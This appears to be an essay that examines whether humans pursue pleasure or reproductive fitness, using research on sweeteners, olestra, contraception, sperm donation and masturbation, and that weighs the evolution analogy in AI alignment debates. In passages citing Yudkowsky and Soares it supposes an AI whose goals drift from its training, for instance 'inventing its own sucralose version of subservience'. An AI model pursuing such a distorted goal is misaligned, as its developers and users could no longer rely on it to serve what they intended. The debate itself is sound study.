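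Eating more sweet food doesn't seem to make people want more of it, either. In the Sweet Tooth trial, Dutch and British researchers gave 180 adults diets with little, a moderate amount or a lot of sweet food for six months. The participants' liking for sweetness didn't change, and afterwards they gradually returned to eating about as much sweet food as before. But even someone who cared only about pleasure might behave this way, since many people find very sweet drinks less pleasant than moderately sweet ones. The stable or falling totals are therefore evidence against an unlimited appetite for sweetness, but weaker evidence about whether people want the pleasure or the food.

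### Why a sweetener is only a partial substitute

Tomasik (2014), an essay on organisms that "fake" their own rewards, observes that the simple part of the nervous system that makes sugar taste good can't tell a convincing sweetener from sugar. A person can find out by reading the label, and a second, unconscious check happens after the food is swallowed.

When someone drinks sugary lemonade, sugar molecules bind to sweet receptors on the tongue, and the taste reaches the brain within about a second. Sucralose binds to the same receptors, so the two are alike up to this point, apart from aftertaste. In the small intestine, the body splits the sugar into glucose and fructose, and a transporter protein carries the glucose into cells in the gut wall. Sensor cells there send a signal up the vagus nerve to the brainstem, and dopamine rises in brain regions involved in motivation. The brain associates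 this signal with the flavour that came just before, and the animal seeks that flavour more strongly next time. Sucralose does not set off the glucose signal, so this part of the learning does not happen.

Ivan de Araujo and colleagues (2008) separated the effects of sweetness and calories using mice that lacked a protein needed to taste sweetness. At first, the mice showed no preference between sugar water and plain water. After several sessions with sugar water always at one spout and plain water at another, they went to the sugar spout more, and sugar raised dopamine in their brains even though they couldn't taste its sweetness. When the researchers repeated the procedure with sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, these mice learned no preference.

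Ordinary mice also learn to prefer sugar to artificial sweetener. Hwei-Ee Tan, Charles Zuker and colleagues (2020) offered them sugar water and equally attractive artificially sweetened water. The mice drank from both bottles at first, but within two days they drank almost entirely from the sugar bottle. Blocking the brainstem neurons that respond to sugar in the gut prevented this preference from developing. In 2022, Diego Bohórquez's laboratory at Duke University got a similar result by using light to silence sensor cells in the gut, after which mice no longer preferred sugar to sucralose. These cells respond to both substances but release a different chemical messenger for each.

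Ana Domingos and colleagues (2013) reversed mice's usual preference for sugar over sucralose by switching on a group of neurons in the hypothalamus, a region that helps control appetite, whenever the mice drank sucralose. This experiment combined direct stimulation with substitution, and it suggests that mice normally prefer sugar because sucralose lacks the later signal, not because they dislike its taste.

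In Berridge and colleagues' terms, a sweetener produces much of the liking that sugar does but less of the learning, and so probably less of the wanting that learning produces. Diet drinks give pleasure with some of the reward missing, which is closer to the opposite of what happened with the cocaine users, who had reward without pleasure when they pressed a button for a dose they couldn't feel.

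Brain scans suggest that people also respond differently to sugar and sucralose. Guido Frank and colleagues (2008) had healthy women taste solutions of each that they couldn't tell apart. Both activated the brain's main taste areas, but sugar produced a stronger response in several regions linked to reward. In a 2025 trial, Kathleen Page's group at the University of Southern California gave 75 young adults sucralose, sugar or plain water on different days. Sucralose increased blood flow in the hypothalamus compared with both other drinks. The researchers think a sweet taste with no rise in blood sugar may disturb the control of appetite. The hunger ratings give this idea only limited support. Participants were hungrier after sucralose than after sugar, which is unsurprising because sugar contains energy, but they were no hungrier than after water.

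Results from mice choosing between two bottles may not carry over to people, many of whom drink diet cola for decades. Caffeine may help sustain the habit, since it can make people fond of the flavours it comes with, and so may the food they eat with the drink. The missing signal still affects how to interpret the base rates. If sugar remains more popular than sweeteners, this need not mean that people care about nourishment itself, because sweeteners may be less rewarding.

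### Olestra

The fat substitute olestra gave people the taste and texture of fried food without the calories from fat. Chemists at Procter & Gamble discovered it in 1968. Ordinary fat has three fatty acids attached to a glycerol molecule, while olestra has six to eight attached to a sugar molecule. This makes olestra too bulky for digestive enzymes to break apart, so it passes through the body.

Because olestra passes through the gut undigested, it can cause cramps and diarrhoea, and it carries away some vitamins. When the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for savoury snacks in 1996, it required manufacturers to add vitamins and print a warning about abdominal cramping and loose stools. Olestra also cost more than ordinary frying oil. Sales of Frito-Lay's olestra crisps reached about $350 million in 1998, their first year on sale nationwide, but had fallen to about $200 million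 by 2000.

At normal serving sizes, olestra's side effects were milder than their reputation. Lawrence Cheskin and colleagues (1998) gave more than a thousand people a free film and a large bag of crisps without telling them whether the crisps contained olestra. Afterwards, 15.8% of those who had eaten olestra reported stomach or bowel symptoms, compared with 17.6% of those who had eaten ordinary crisps. The olestra group also ate less and rated the taste slightly lower. Procter & Gamble paid for the study, and a single evening gives little evidence about people who eat the crisps every day. But every packet carried a warning about bowel symptoms, and few shoppers will accept even a small risk of diarrhoea for a snack. The FDA dropped the warning in 2003, after most of the public had lost interest.

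Some people did use olestra to get more of the pleasure. Debra Miller and colleagues (1998) offered people crisps every afternoon for ten days at a time, either ordinary or made with olestra. Dieters who knew which crisps were fat-free ate more of those than of the ordinary ones, though they still got less fat and energy from the snack. Statistics on sweeteners mostly don't show this behaviour. The wish to stay slim had kept these dieters from eating as many crisps as they wanted, and the fat-free label removed that restraint.

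### Whether anyone could have predicted ice cream

Sweet and fatty foods have become a standard example in arguments about AI. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who study human evolution and try to guess what humans will eat once humans have the technology to make anything. As Liu (2025) explains in *I Ate Bear Fat to Prove a Point*, the aliens could work out that humans would crave fat, sugar and salt. They might then wrongly predict that humans would choose bear fat with honey and salt flakes, which fits those cravings at least as well as ice cream does. AI developers know how they trained a system, much as the aliens know what shaped human appetites. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers can't predict what the system will want when it has more options, and warn of an AI "inventing its own sucralose version of subservience".

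In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Soares explains why an AI's good behaviour early on gives little reassurance. Our ancestors' taste for sweet and fatty food led them to eat fairly healthily. Someone watching them devour a honeycomb might have suspected a sweet tooth, but the difference between wanting tasty food and wanting nourishment only became obvious with Oreos and fast food. After conceding an objection to the example, Yudkowsky restated it in an online comment and added that ice cream has to be cold, which doesn't correspond to anything obvious in the ancestral environment.

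Liu bought a jar of bear fat from a company in Vermont and served it with honey and salt at a writing residency. Six people filled in the survey reported in *And it was surprisingly good*. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one gave both full marks. Nobody scored the bear fat below 7 out of 10. Liu calls the sample very biased, since only people willing to eat bear fat took part. Yudkowsky replied that the dish is still not a popular supermarket treat. But that is because bears are very hard to farm, as other commenters pointed out. Aliens who knew about farming could have ruled out bear fat and guessed cream and plant sugar instead.

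How predictable human tastes were depends on how exact the prediction has to be. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the book, Falk Lieder argued that ice cream, sucralose and contraception were all broadly predictable. He reasoned that an animal with limited brainpower must recognize food or a mate from a few features, so it will also respond to new things that share those features. Erich Grunewald answered that this argument works for simple cases but not for poetry, chess or monasticism, which are also important parts of human life.

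It was easy to foresee that humans would enjoy something sweet that didn't feed them, but very hard to foresee which substance it would be. According to *There is way too much serendipity*, chemists found nearly all the popular synthetic sweeteners by accident. Shashikant Phadnis, who discovered sucralose, is said to have misheard an instruction to "test" a compound as "taste". AI developers may likewise be able to foresee a problem in general terms without knowing enough to prevent it.

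Quintin Pope had already objected to the ice cream example when Yudkowsky used it in an earlier interview. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope argues that ordinary reinforcement learning explains why people like ice cream. A person eats it, gets a reward from the sugar, fat and salt, and becomes more inclined to eat it again. The lesson he draws for AI is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions".

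Pope also thinks the comparison confuses two kinds of change. The worry about AI is that a system trained in one setting will behave differently in another. But each modern person starts learning afresh in a world that already contains ice cream, rather than learning to eat gazelle meat first and encountering ice cream later. On this view, the ancestral and modern diets result from two separate training runs, so it is no surprise that they differ.

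One reply to Pope's post accepted most of this account and said that Yudkowsky would tell nearly the same story. The disagreement is over what follows from it. Evolution produced the reward system but could not change it in time when people invented new ways of triggering it. Pope thinks developers are better placed because they choose the training data and can see what they are rewarding. Other commenters answered that developers, too, choose a general rule for giving rewards rather than each reward, and that a system that keeps learning in the world will meet situations they never considered. Pope's advice is sound, but developers can follow it only if they recognise the bad actions in time.

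The research on the gut favours Pope's explanation of human tastes. People's enthusiasm for a food depends on the rewards it delivers, including some that come after swallowing, which is why sucralose is a weaker substitute than its taste suggests. Sucralose is also an odd example of desire separating from its original purpose, because most people who choose it are trying to avoid excess calories, which in a rich country is probably good for their survival. Ice cream is a better example, since people eat it for pleasure, often despite the consequences.

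The economist Robin Hanson makes a broader objection in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), arguing that the book's reasoning proves too much. If we can predict almost nothing from a mind's training or selection about what it will later want, the same must be true of our own descendants, whose values will also change through selection and culture. We would then have to fear them as much as AI. Hanson also doubts that past training is such a poor guide, and suggests that people might have a long period in which to react to what AI systems do and reward the behaviour they like.

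One of the book's authors replied under Hanson's post that good things last when creatures who value them deliberately make others who do. In this view, random changes to an engine's design will break it, but a competent engineer's changes need not. Hanson then asked whether such informed changes are really easier to make in human descendants than in AI. His question is fair, since the book's argument depends so much on that difference. The ice cream example can't settle it, because nobody designed the human appetite and its failures show only what happens without an engineer. Hanson and the book's authors disagree about how good the engineers will be.

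## Contraception, and whether people pursue reproduction

Contraception is the usual example in arguments that people don't pursue fitness, and it separates pleasure from its biological purpose more completely than sucralose does. A couple relying on a vasectomy or an implant get all or nearly all of the sexual reward that a couple trying for a baby get. Contraceptive use therefore shows fairly directly what people do when they can have the reward without the consequence. But people differ in which consequence they are avoiding. Some want no children at all, while many more want two children rather than six, or a baby in three years.

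### How many people use contraception

In 2024, 871 million women used a modern method of contraception, up from 552 million in 1994, according to the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2025). Modern methods include pills, implants, injections, intrauterine devices, condoms and sterilisation. Traditional methods are mainly withdrawal and avoiding sex on fertile days. The UN counts a woman as a user if her partner uses a method, so the total includes women who rely on a partner's condoms or vasectomy.

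Those 871 million were nearly 78% of the women aged 15 to 49 who wanted to avoid pregnancy, but a much smaller share of all women that age. WHO's *Family planning/contraception methods* (2025) counts 1.9 billion women in that age group worldwide in 2021, of whom 1.1 billion had a need for family planning and 874 million used a modern method. WHO's number is slightly higher despite being for an earlier year, probably because it comes from an older set of estimates and not because use fell. *Hormonal contraception and mental health* reports higher rates among women who are married or living with a partner. For the United States, *Current Contraceptive Status Among Females Ages 15–49* (Daniels and Abma, 2025) reports what the 5,586 women and girls interviewed in the latest National Survey of Family Growth were using in the month of the survey.

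| Women aged 15–49 | What counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women worldwide, 2021 | Modern method | 46% | Calculated from WHO |
| Women worldwide who want to avoid pregnancy, 2024 | Modern method | Nearly 78% | UN DESA |
| Married or partnered women worldwide | Any method | About 65% | *Hormonal contraception and mental health* |
| Married or partnered women worldwide | Modern method | Nearly 59% | *Hormonal contraception and mental health* |
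| All American women, 2022–23 | Any method | 54.3% | Daniels and Abma |

Estimates of how many women go without contraception also depend on the definition. WHO reports that 164 million women have an unmet need, meaning they want to avoid or delay pregnancy but use no method. *Five myths*, from the UN's reproductive health agency, UNFPA, gives 259 million because it includes women who rely on traditional methods. Few of these women forgo contraception because they want more descendants. UN DESA's explanations for low use in sub-Saharan Africa include poor access, religious and social norms, and women's lack of control over the decision.

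Female sterilisation is the most widely used contraceptive method worldwide. *Ethnoracial and rural-urban differences in female sterilization* reports that about 219 million women rely on it, roughly one in nine women of reproductive age. In the United States, 11.5% of women have had the operation for contraception, and another 5.6% have partners who have had a vasectomy, according to NCHS's *Contraceptive Use*. Among American women in their forties, 26.4% use female sterilisation. It is far more common among women without a high school diploma (27.4%) than among graduates (6.0%), who more often use pills, condoms and long-acting devices.

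The previous American survey, in 2017–2019, found much higher rates. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Current contraceptive status in women aged 15-49 in the United States* gives 65.3% for all methods and 18.1% for female sterilisation. But the way people are questioned has since changed, fewer now respond, and Daniels and Abma advise caution in comparing the results. Sterilisation is meant to be permanent, so the number of sterilised women is unlikely to have really fallen by more than a third in about four years.

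Women who don't use contraception in a given month are rarely trying to have a child. Of the American women surveyed, 22.4% were not using it because they had never had sex with a man or had not done so in the past three months. Others were already pregnant, had just given birth or were infertile. Nearly all American women use contraception at some point in their lives.

### How many sexual acts could lead to a birth

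The American survey allows a rough estimate of the share of sexual acts that could lead to a birth. Leaving out the 22.4% of women who had not recently had sex, 77.6% remain. Contraceptive users are 54.3 of those 77.6 percentage points, or 70%, so about 30% of sexually active women are not using any method. A woman can conceive on only about six days of a typical 28-day cycle, which is 21% of the time. If users and non-users have sex equally often, and at random times in the month, then

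0.30 × 0.21 ≈ 0.06

and about 6% of acts of intercourse could lead to a birth. This ignores contraceptive failures, which would raise the figure a little. But it treats pregnant and infertile women as able to conceive, so the true share is probably lower. Counting oral sex, gay and lesbian sex, and sex after the menopause would lower it further.

Very few sexual acts produce a child. The United States has about 75 million women aged 15 to 49 and 3.6 million births a year. If the 77.6% of these women who are sexually active have sex once a week on average, that makes about 3 billion acts a year, or roughly one birth per 800 acts.

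The ratio of sex acts to births was already high before modern contraception. Among the !Kung, foragers in the Kalahari Desert, births in the mid-twentieth century came about four years apart, largely because mothers breastfed for so long. A couple having sex once a week would have had sex about 200 times per birth. On these rough assumptions, modern Americans have only about four times as much sex per child as foragers did.

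Throughout history, most human sex probably could not have caused a pregnancy. People have sex during pregnancy, while breastfeeding suppresses ovulation, and after menopause. Women give no obvious outward sign of ovulation, so couples have sex throughout the cycle. Some of this sex may have helped fitness by keeping parents together while they raised a child, so infertile sex is not necessarily a loophole. Contraception is a loophole because it can reduce the number of children a person has over a lifetime. People tried to separate sex from conception long before the pill. *A global perspective on contemporary trends in the use of withdrawal* notes that couples used withdrawal and periodic abstinence in the past and in some countries still do.

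### Delaying, stopping and avoiding children altogether

Contraception does not always reduce the number of surviving children a woman has. Births very close together are riskier, so a woman who takes the pill for two years after her first baby may end up with as many surviving children as she would have had otherwise. Demographers call this spacing, and it could even increase fitness. Limiting means stopping once a couple have all the children they want, and the clearest case is sterilisation after a second or third child. A smaller group uses contraception to have no children at all.

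People have fewer children than they could mostly because they deliberately limit births. In the early twentieth century, married women among the Hutterites, a North American religious community that did not use contraception, had about nine or ten children on average. The world average is now 2.2 per woman, down from 2.9 in 1994, and UN DESA reports that more than two-thirds of people live in countries where it is below 2.1, the level that keeps a population steady in the long run. Kantorová and Bongaarts (2024), in *Contraceptive Change and Fertility Transition*, attribute the decline over the past half-century mainly to women increasingly wanting smaller families and adopting contraception to have them.

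But people in rich countries often want more children than they have. In 2023, 45% of Americans told the polling firm Gallup that the ideal family has three or more. A YouGov survey in 14 countries for the UN Population Fund in 2025 found that 39% of respondents had had, or expected to have, fewer children than they wanted because of money. People can name an ideal family size without having to raise the children, so their answers may exaggerate how many they would choose to have. Even if the answers are accurate, these ideals are far below the nine or ten children that Hutterite women had.

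About one in five Americans aged 50 or over has no children, and many of them did not choose this. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of this group, 39% said that it just never happened, while 31% gave not wanting children as a major reason. Among childless people under 50 who did not expect to have children, 57% gave that reason. The younger group leaves out people who still hope for a child, so the comparison exaggerates the change between generations. In a 2022 study of Michigan adults, Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal found that about 22% neither had nor wanted children. Childlessness was also common before the pill. About a fifth of American women born around 1900 never had a child.

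Most people want a small number of children, and some go to great trouble to have them. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, an essay arguing that evolution did a better job of aligning humans than its critics allow, points to couples who go through IVF. The pleasure of sex plays no part in conceiving this way, and couples endure injections, expense and repeated disappointment. Robert Wright's account, in which people love sex and then come to love the children who result, leaves out this prior wish for children. In the Econlib post that quotes Wright, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that most women and even most men admit to some "baby fever". Yet people with baby fever want a family rather than as many descendants as possible. They usually stop at two or three children, and many who cannot have their own adopt.

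### Whether smaller families leave more descendants

A small family could still be good for fitness if the children did well enough. Birds that lay too many eggs may raise fewer chicks than birds that lay a moderate number, because they cannot feed every chick that hatches. Biologists call this a trade-off between the quantity and quality of offspring. Perhaps parents who have two children and send both to university end up with more great-grandchildren than parents who have five.

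This trade-off may have become sharper. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* explains that children in modern economies no longer help earn the family's living, and relatives are less available to look after them. Children also need years of schooling before they can compete for good jobs. Parents now have more reason to invest heavily in each child, and each additional sibling dilutes that investment. Many evolutionary demographers have argued that low fertility may be adaptive for this reason.

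The argument works only if the advantages lead to more births. Someone with two children will have more grandchildren than someone with four only if each of the two has more than twice as many children as each of the four. This could happen when many children die young. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* used Finnish church registers from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries to follow three generations. Among landless families, each extra birth added less to a mother's fitness than the one before, because fewer of her children survived to have children of their own. Landowning families did not show this pattern.

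A large difference in later births is much less likely where nearly all children survive. Hillard Kaplan and colleagues (1995) looked for such a difference among about 7,000 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and found that the men with the most children also had the most grandchildren.

Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012) had a stronger test because they could follow families for longer. They traced the descendants of 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. People who had fewer children had descendants who did better at school and earned more. This benefit lasted for generations and was greatest in families that were already well off. But these descendants did not have more children to make up for the smaller families they came from, and the number of children a person had strongly predicted how many descendants they had in later generations.

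The Swedish families were therefore trading descendants for prosperity. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that researchers had long assumed that people in industrial societies do not maximise fitness, which may partly explain why they studied these societies less than small-scale ones. A 2025 review, *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, still leaves open whether investing heavily in a few children or having more children with less for each produces more descendants in the long run. Sweden in those decades was also peaceful and increasingly rich. In a famine or a war, inherited wealth might determine whose children survived, as land apparently helped to do in Finland. But parents in Stockholm today who stop at two children are probably not planning for a distant famine, and the best evidence is that they will have fewer descendants than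 if they had more children.

### Sperm donation

Sperm donation is roughly the reverse of contraception, since a donor can have many biological children without the sex, companionship or family life that usually go with them. If people wanted reproductive fitness for its own sake, donation would be extremely popular with men.

A commenter on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* argued that sperm donation is a more telling example than condoms. By donating through clinics or privately online, a man could have hundreds of children for little more than the cost of travel. Most men have one or two, so they are passing up an increase of more than 10,000%. The commenter compared this with the gene variants that let adults digest milk, which gave an advantage of about 5% and are among the strongest known cases of recent selection in humans. The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect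 lessons from human alignment*, mentions a Dutch donor who may have 1,000 biological children. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered him to stop donating to new parents.

Official donation offers less than this, because rules limit how often clinics may use one man's sperm. In Britain the limit is ten families per donor, which might mean fifteen children, still many times the average. Yet only a few hundred men a year register as new donors in Britain, out of more than ten million of a suitable age. *Danish sperm donors and the ethics of donation and selection* reports that some British clinics import Danish sperm because they have too few British donors.

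Many more men apply than become donors. Allan Pacey and colleagues (2023), cited in *Coping with rejection as a sperm donor*, followed 11,712 men who had applied over two years to Cryos, a large sperm bank, in Denmark and the United States. Cryos accepted 444, or about 4%. More than half of the applicants dropped out, and others failed the health checks or had sperm that did not survive freezing well. A low acceptance rate would not put off someone who wanted descendants above all, because a 4% chance of fifteen children averages 0.6 of a child, which is a lot for filling in some forms and visiting a clinic a few times.

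Sperm donors mostly say they donate for the money, to learn about the quality of their sperm, or to help people who cannot otherwise have a child. A 2013 review by Uschi Van den Broeck and colleagues also found some donors who mentioned passing on their genes, but this motive is too weak or too rare to keep sperm banks supplied.

Men have understandable reasons not to donate sperm. In Britain, for example, donors must agree that their offspring can learn the donor's identity at 18. Partners may object, and some men dislike the idea of strangers bringing up their children. But someone who cared mainly about fitness would consider these drawbacks small, and would be pleased that strangers were paying for the upbringing. That so many men care about these drawbacks is evidence that they want fatherhood for the relationship with their children.

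Egg donation is a less useful test because it involves hormone injections and a minor operation. *An analysis of the outcome of 2,443 women applying to be donors* found that 2.5% of applicants to Cryos in the United States finished the process and had eggs frozen.

### How selection for fitness produced other desires

Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains why natural selection, which favours whatever spreads genes, did not produce people who want to spread their genes. Such people are possible in principle, and they would not need separate drives such as hunger or lust. They would eat because they had worked out that food helps them reproduce, lose interest in sweets once sweets became harmful, and see no point in sex with a condom.

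But selection had to build on existing brains. Long before humans, animals learned through reward, and none could work out that fat eaten in autumn would lead to offspring the next summer, so selection could only favour brains that found fat rewarding at the moment of eating. When human ancestors began to reason about the future, they used this ability to get more of what they already found rewarding. This took only a small change to the brain, whereas replacing all the old rewards with one explicit goal would have meant rebuilding it. Selection for a single outcome therefore left people with what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire", including sex, status, music and love for their children.

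In the So8res post, Soares grants that parents love their children, but asks whether they care that their children have genomes. If a daughter could move her mind into a computer and leave her DNA behind, most parents who believed she was still the same person would go on loving her. This suggests that loving a child is different from caring about one's genes, even though selection produced that love because it helped the genes spread.

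Soares also distinguishes two claims that people often conflate. The first, which he considers uncontroversial, is that humans regularly give up fitness for other things. The second is that if an AI cared about human values only as much as humans care about fitness, the results would be terrible for us. Contraceptive statistics and sperm bank records support the first claim. The second depends on how AI systems acquire goals and how much power they have, and birth rates are not evidence about either.

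### Whether fitness was ever the target

Some critics deny that selection was aiming at fitness. Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology whom dynomight mentions as a dissenter, argues that selection is for traits, and that fitness measures how strongly selection favours them. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional debate between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, makes the point with cattle. A farmer who lets only the best milkers breed is selecting for milk. The best milkers also have the most calves, and so the highest fitness, but it would be odd to say that the farmer was breeding cows for fitness. By the same standard, nature selected humans to find mates, gather food, make allies and avoid disease. People still want all of these things, so selection seems to have produced roughly what it selected for.

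dynomight disagrees, because selection favours such traits only while they lead to descendants. Someone who is brilliant at making attractive people laugh but never has children will not pass on the talent. A farmer, on the other hand, can go on choosing good milkers whatever else changes.

The critics also need a way to decide which traits count. If they counted everything people now do as something selection favoured, no behaviour could count as a failure. dynomight compares this to painting a target around an arrow, and gives the example of claiming that humans are well designed for watching short videos on their phones. To avoid this, dynomight takes a published list of basic human motives that plausibly helped our ancestors to reproduce, and scores how strongly modern people still pursue each one. Status gets 10 out of 10, parenting 7 and friendship 6, and the average across the list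 is 8.2. dynomight admits the scores are made up, but they are a useful reminder that people who no longer have large families still have most of the desires that once led to them.

In both descriptions, people want partners and children and mostly ignore how many copies of their genes they pass on. The descriptions differ on whether contraception counts as a failure. It is a large failure if selection was for reproduction. But if selection was for wanting sex, children, status and security all at once, a couple who stop at two children so they can afford a house are balancing desires that people have always had to balance. Foragers faced similar choices, and in many societies parents who could not feed another baby abandoned it.

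In *The Standard Analogy*, the optimist is hopeful about AI because developers can give a system feedback on billions of separate examples of what they want, whereas natural selection only favoured genes that spread. The pessimist replies that even breeders who select for a specific trait get surprises. When they chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. The optimist answers that a breeder who had thought carefully could have foreseen this. They disagree about how often careful people can prevent such surprises, and neither the contraception example nor the ice cream example can settle that.

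### People who have wanted many descendants

Caplan makes a different objection, that people have often longed for many descendants, just as a simple Darwinian would predict. In Genesis, God promises Abraham descendants as numerous as the stars, and other books of the Bible treat many offspring as a blessing and few as a punishment. Kings and nobles planned marriages to continue their lines. Some religious movements still encourage very large families.

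This weakens one part of Yudkowsky's case. Nobody before the twentieth century had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, as he says, but Abraham understood the idea of having many descendants, which would have been a good guide to fitness in the ancient world. So ignorance of genetics can't be the whole reason people didn't make having many descendants their main aim.

However, a promise made to a nation may not be good evidence of what its parents wanted. One reader of Caplan's post suggested that members of a warlike people want many fellow tribesmen but would rather someone else raised the children. The emperor Augustus, for example, penalised Romans who stayed unmarried or childless and gave privileges to parents of three or more, which would have been unnecessary if Romans had already wanted as many children as possible. Noble families also cared about land and titles, and some sent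 younger children into the church so that the estate would not have to support more branches of the family. Roman aristocrats without a son often adopted one, which preserved the family name without passing on their genes.

Another reader asked why, if people so strongly want huge numbers of children, so many use contraception as soon as they can get it. Behaviour seems the better guide to what people want. A minority may want as many descendants as possible, and a culture can clearly teach that wish, but in most countries the majority have far fewer children than they could.

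### Population growth

There are more than eight billion humans and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that humans are therefore very successful by evolution's supposed measure, reproduction, and that the usual story of evolution failing to align us with it is backwards.

Population growth is good evidence that human intelligence helped our genes to spread, but poor evidence that people were trying to spread them. The population grew fast over the past two centuries mainly because cleaner water, better food and vaccines kept more children alive. Parents wanted their children to live, but they responded to falling death rates by having fewer children, and the average number of births per woman has more than halved since the 1960s. A commenter in *Are humans misaligned with evolution* observed that human genes have been copied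 a great many times without people wanting to copy them.

The growth of a species also differs from evolutionary success within it. Natural selection favors genes that spread faster than their rivals in the same population, so a vaccine that saves everybody's children gives none of them an advantage. Current numbers may not last either, since the UN projects that the world population will peak in the 2080s and then begin to fall.

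### Whether contraception is too new

Modern contraception has existed for only a few generations, so selection has hardly had time to respond. Evolutionary demographers call this explanation adaptive lag. As *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* summarises it, natural selection never shaped people to choose the best family size, and modern contraception has now separated sex from reproduction. But contraception can't have started the decline in birth rates by itself, because French birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century, when couples had little beyond withdrawal and abstinence.

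In a comment on Caplan's post, the economist Jason Collins predicted that selection would eventually favour people who have large families even when they can easily avoid it. If the desire for children is partly inherited, people who feel it strongly will make up a growing share of each generation. In a 2019 model with Lionel Page, Collins added inherited differences in fertility to population forecasts and found that birth rates in rich countries would tend to recover, making the world population larger than the UN expected.

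Another commenter expected the change within three or four generations, which is probably too fast. Suppose that 10% of people have a disposition that gives them 10% more children than everyone else, and that their children always inherit it. Each generation, the ratio of people with the disposition to people without it grows by a factor of 1.1. It starts at 1 to 9, so the number of generations needed to reach 1 to 1 is

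ln 9 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 23

or about six centuries. Reaching a majority in three or four generations would require a disposition that doubled the number of children. Some strict religious communities do have families that large, but they pass on the habit mainly by teaching it, and some of their children leave.

Even a complete recovery in birth rates would not mean that people had begun to pursue fitness. Selection might make babies more appealing or make people more careless with contraceptive pills, and either change would spread genes as effectively as an explicit wish to spread them. Such a recovery would also do little to reassure people who use contraception as a warning about AI, because a correction that takes centuries would come too late.

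dynomight raises a related point about culture. Many people want children partly because their parents and neighbours brought them up to value families, and birth rates might be lower still without this. If so, today's birth rates overstate how much of the desire for children comes from our genes.

### What contraceptive users want from sex

The evidence that people do not pursue fitness is strong, and none of the replies undermines it. But some writers also assume that people who use contraception are pursuing pleasure. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* describes the human goal as "feeling really good" and says that protected sex satisfies it. dynomight says that people happily "reward hack" their basic motives. But a woman with an implant who has sex with her husband because she wants him is not reward hacking, since she is pursuing him rather than pleasure.

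Cindy Meston and David Buss (2007) collected 237 reasons for having sex and asked 1,549 American students to rate how often each had applied to them. Attraction to the person, physical pleasure and the wish to show affection ranked near the top for both men and women. Most people probably have several of these motives at once and could not say how much each contributed.

The choice of contraceptive method also doesn't show whether people care only about pleasure. Many couples use condoms although they find sex less pleasurable with them, so they will give up some pleasure to avoid a pregnancy or an infection. But a person who cared only about pleasure might do the same, because a baby would disrupt their sleep for years. Sterilisation doesn't reduce pleasure, so it suits couples whether or not pleasure is their only motive.

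One of dynomight's readers pointed out that people accept a pill that lets them have sex without children, but would be disturbed by a pill that gave them the feelings of parenthood without a child, or of love without a partner. Masturbation also leaves out the partner, so how often people choose it when they could have a partner is better evidence than contraceptive use of how much they want the pleasure itself.

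## Masturbation and pornography

Masturbation is a form of substitution, since touching oneself sets off much the same response as a partner's touch. It is free, requires no technology and is much older than our species, so unlike modern contraception, it is old enough for selection to have acted on it. Most men and many women masturbate, but the inclination should have become rare if early humans had often chosen it over finding a mate, because those most inclined to do so would have had the fewest children.

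### How common masturbation is

Some of the best figures come from the National Survey of Sexual Attitudes and Lifestyles (Natsal), which samples British people at random about once a decade. *New research reveals masturbation is on the rise* (Petrova, 2025) reports a comparison of Natsal's second and third waves. *A Seemingly Paradoxical Relationship Between Masturbation Frequency and Sexual Satisfaction* has figures for Norwegian adults of all ages. *Prevalence of Masturbation and Associated Factors Among Older Adults* (Fischer, Graham and colleagues, 2021) covers people aged 60 to 75 in four European countries. *Historical Trends in Sexual Activity and Sexual Health in France (1992–2023)* (Bajos, Bozon and colleagues, 2026) compares three national surveys, and *Is Ejaculation Frequency in Men Related to General and Mental Health?* cites an American sample.

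| People | What counted | Women | Men | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britons aged 16–44, 1999–2001 | Past month | 37.0% | 73.4% | Petrova |
| Britons aged 16–44, 2010–12 | Past month | 40.3% | 77.5% | Petrova |
| Norwegian adults | Past month | 66% | 84% | *A Seemingly Paradoxical Relationship* |
| Europeans aged 60–75, four countries | Past month | 27–40% | 41–65% | Fischer and colleagues |
| Americans | Past year | 38% | 61% | *Is Ejaculation Frequency in Men Related to General and Mental Health?* |
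| French people aged 18–69, 2023 | Ever | 72.9% | 92.6% | Bajos and colleagues |

Men masturbate more often than women, so the gap between the sexes is widest when researchers ask about a short period. In the British survey of 2010–12, 24% of women said they had never masturbated, and about 36% had done so but not in the past month. In Norway, the most common answer was two or three times a week among men and two or three times a month among women. The share of men who answered two or three times a week fell from 40% of those under 30 to 7% of those aged 70 or over.

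The American figures in the table are lower than those from Indiana University's 2009 national survey, in which about 84% of men and 72% of women in their late twenties had masturbated alone in the past year. Among people over 70, 46% of men and 33% of women had done so. The Indiana participants answered online, which probably made them more willing to admit to masturbating.

Embarrassment affects all these numbers. The first Natsal, in 1990, left out questions about masturbation, partly because people found the subject awkward in trial interviews. In *Masturbation Among Malaysian Young Adults*, 69 of 621 participants contradicted themselves, for example by giving the age at which they first masturbated and then saying they never had. Fifty-one of the 69 were women, so surveys may exaggerate the difference between the sexes.

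Reported rates of masturbation have risen over time, but Sex and Psychology's *How Masturbation Trends Have Changed Over Time* notes that people may have become more willing to report it. The French surveys allow a rough check, because the share of a generation that has ever masturbated should change little after middle age. In 1992, 63% of women in their thirties said they had, and in 2023, when that generation was in its sixties, the figure was still 63%. So greater openness doesn't seem to explain the whole rise among French women from 42% to 73%. Much of it came from younger generations replacing older ones.

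### Pornography

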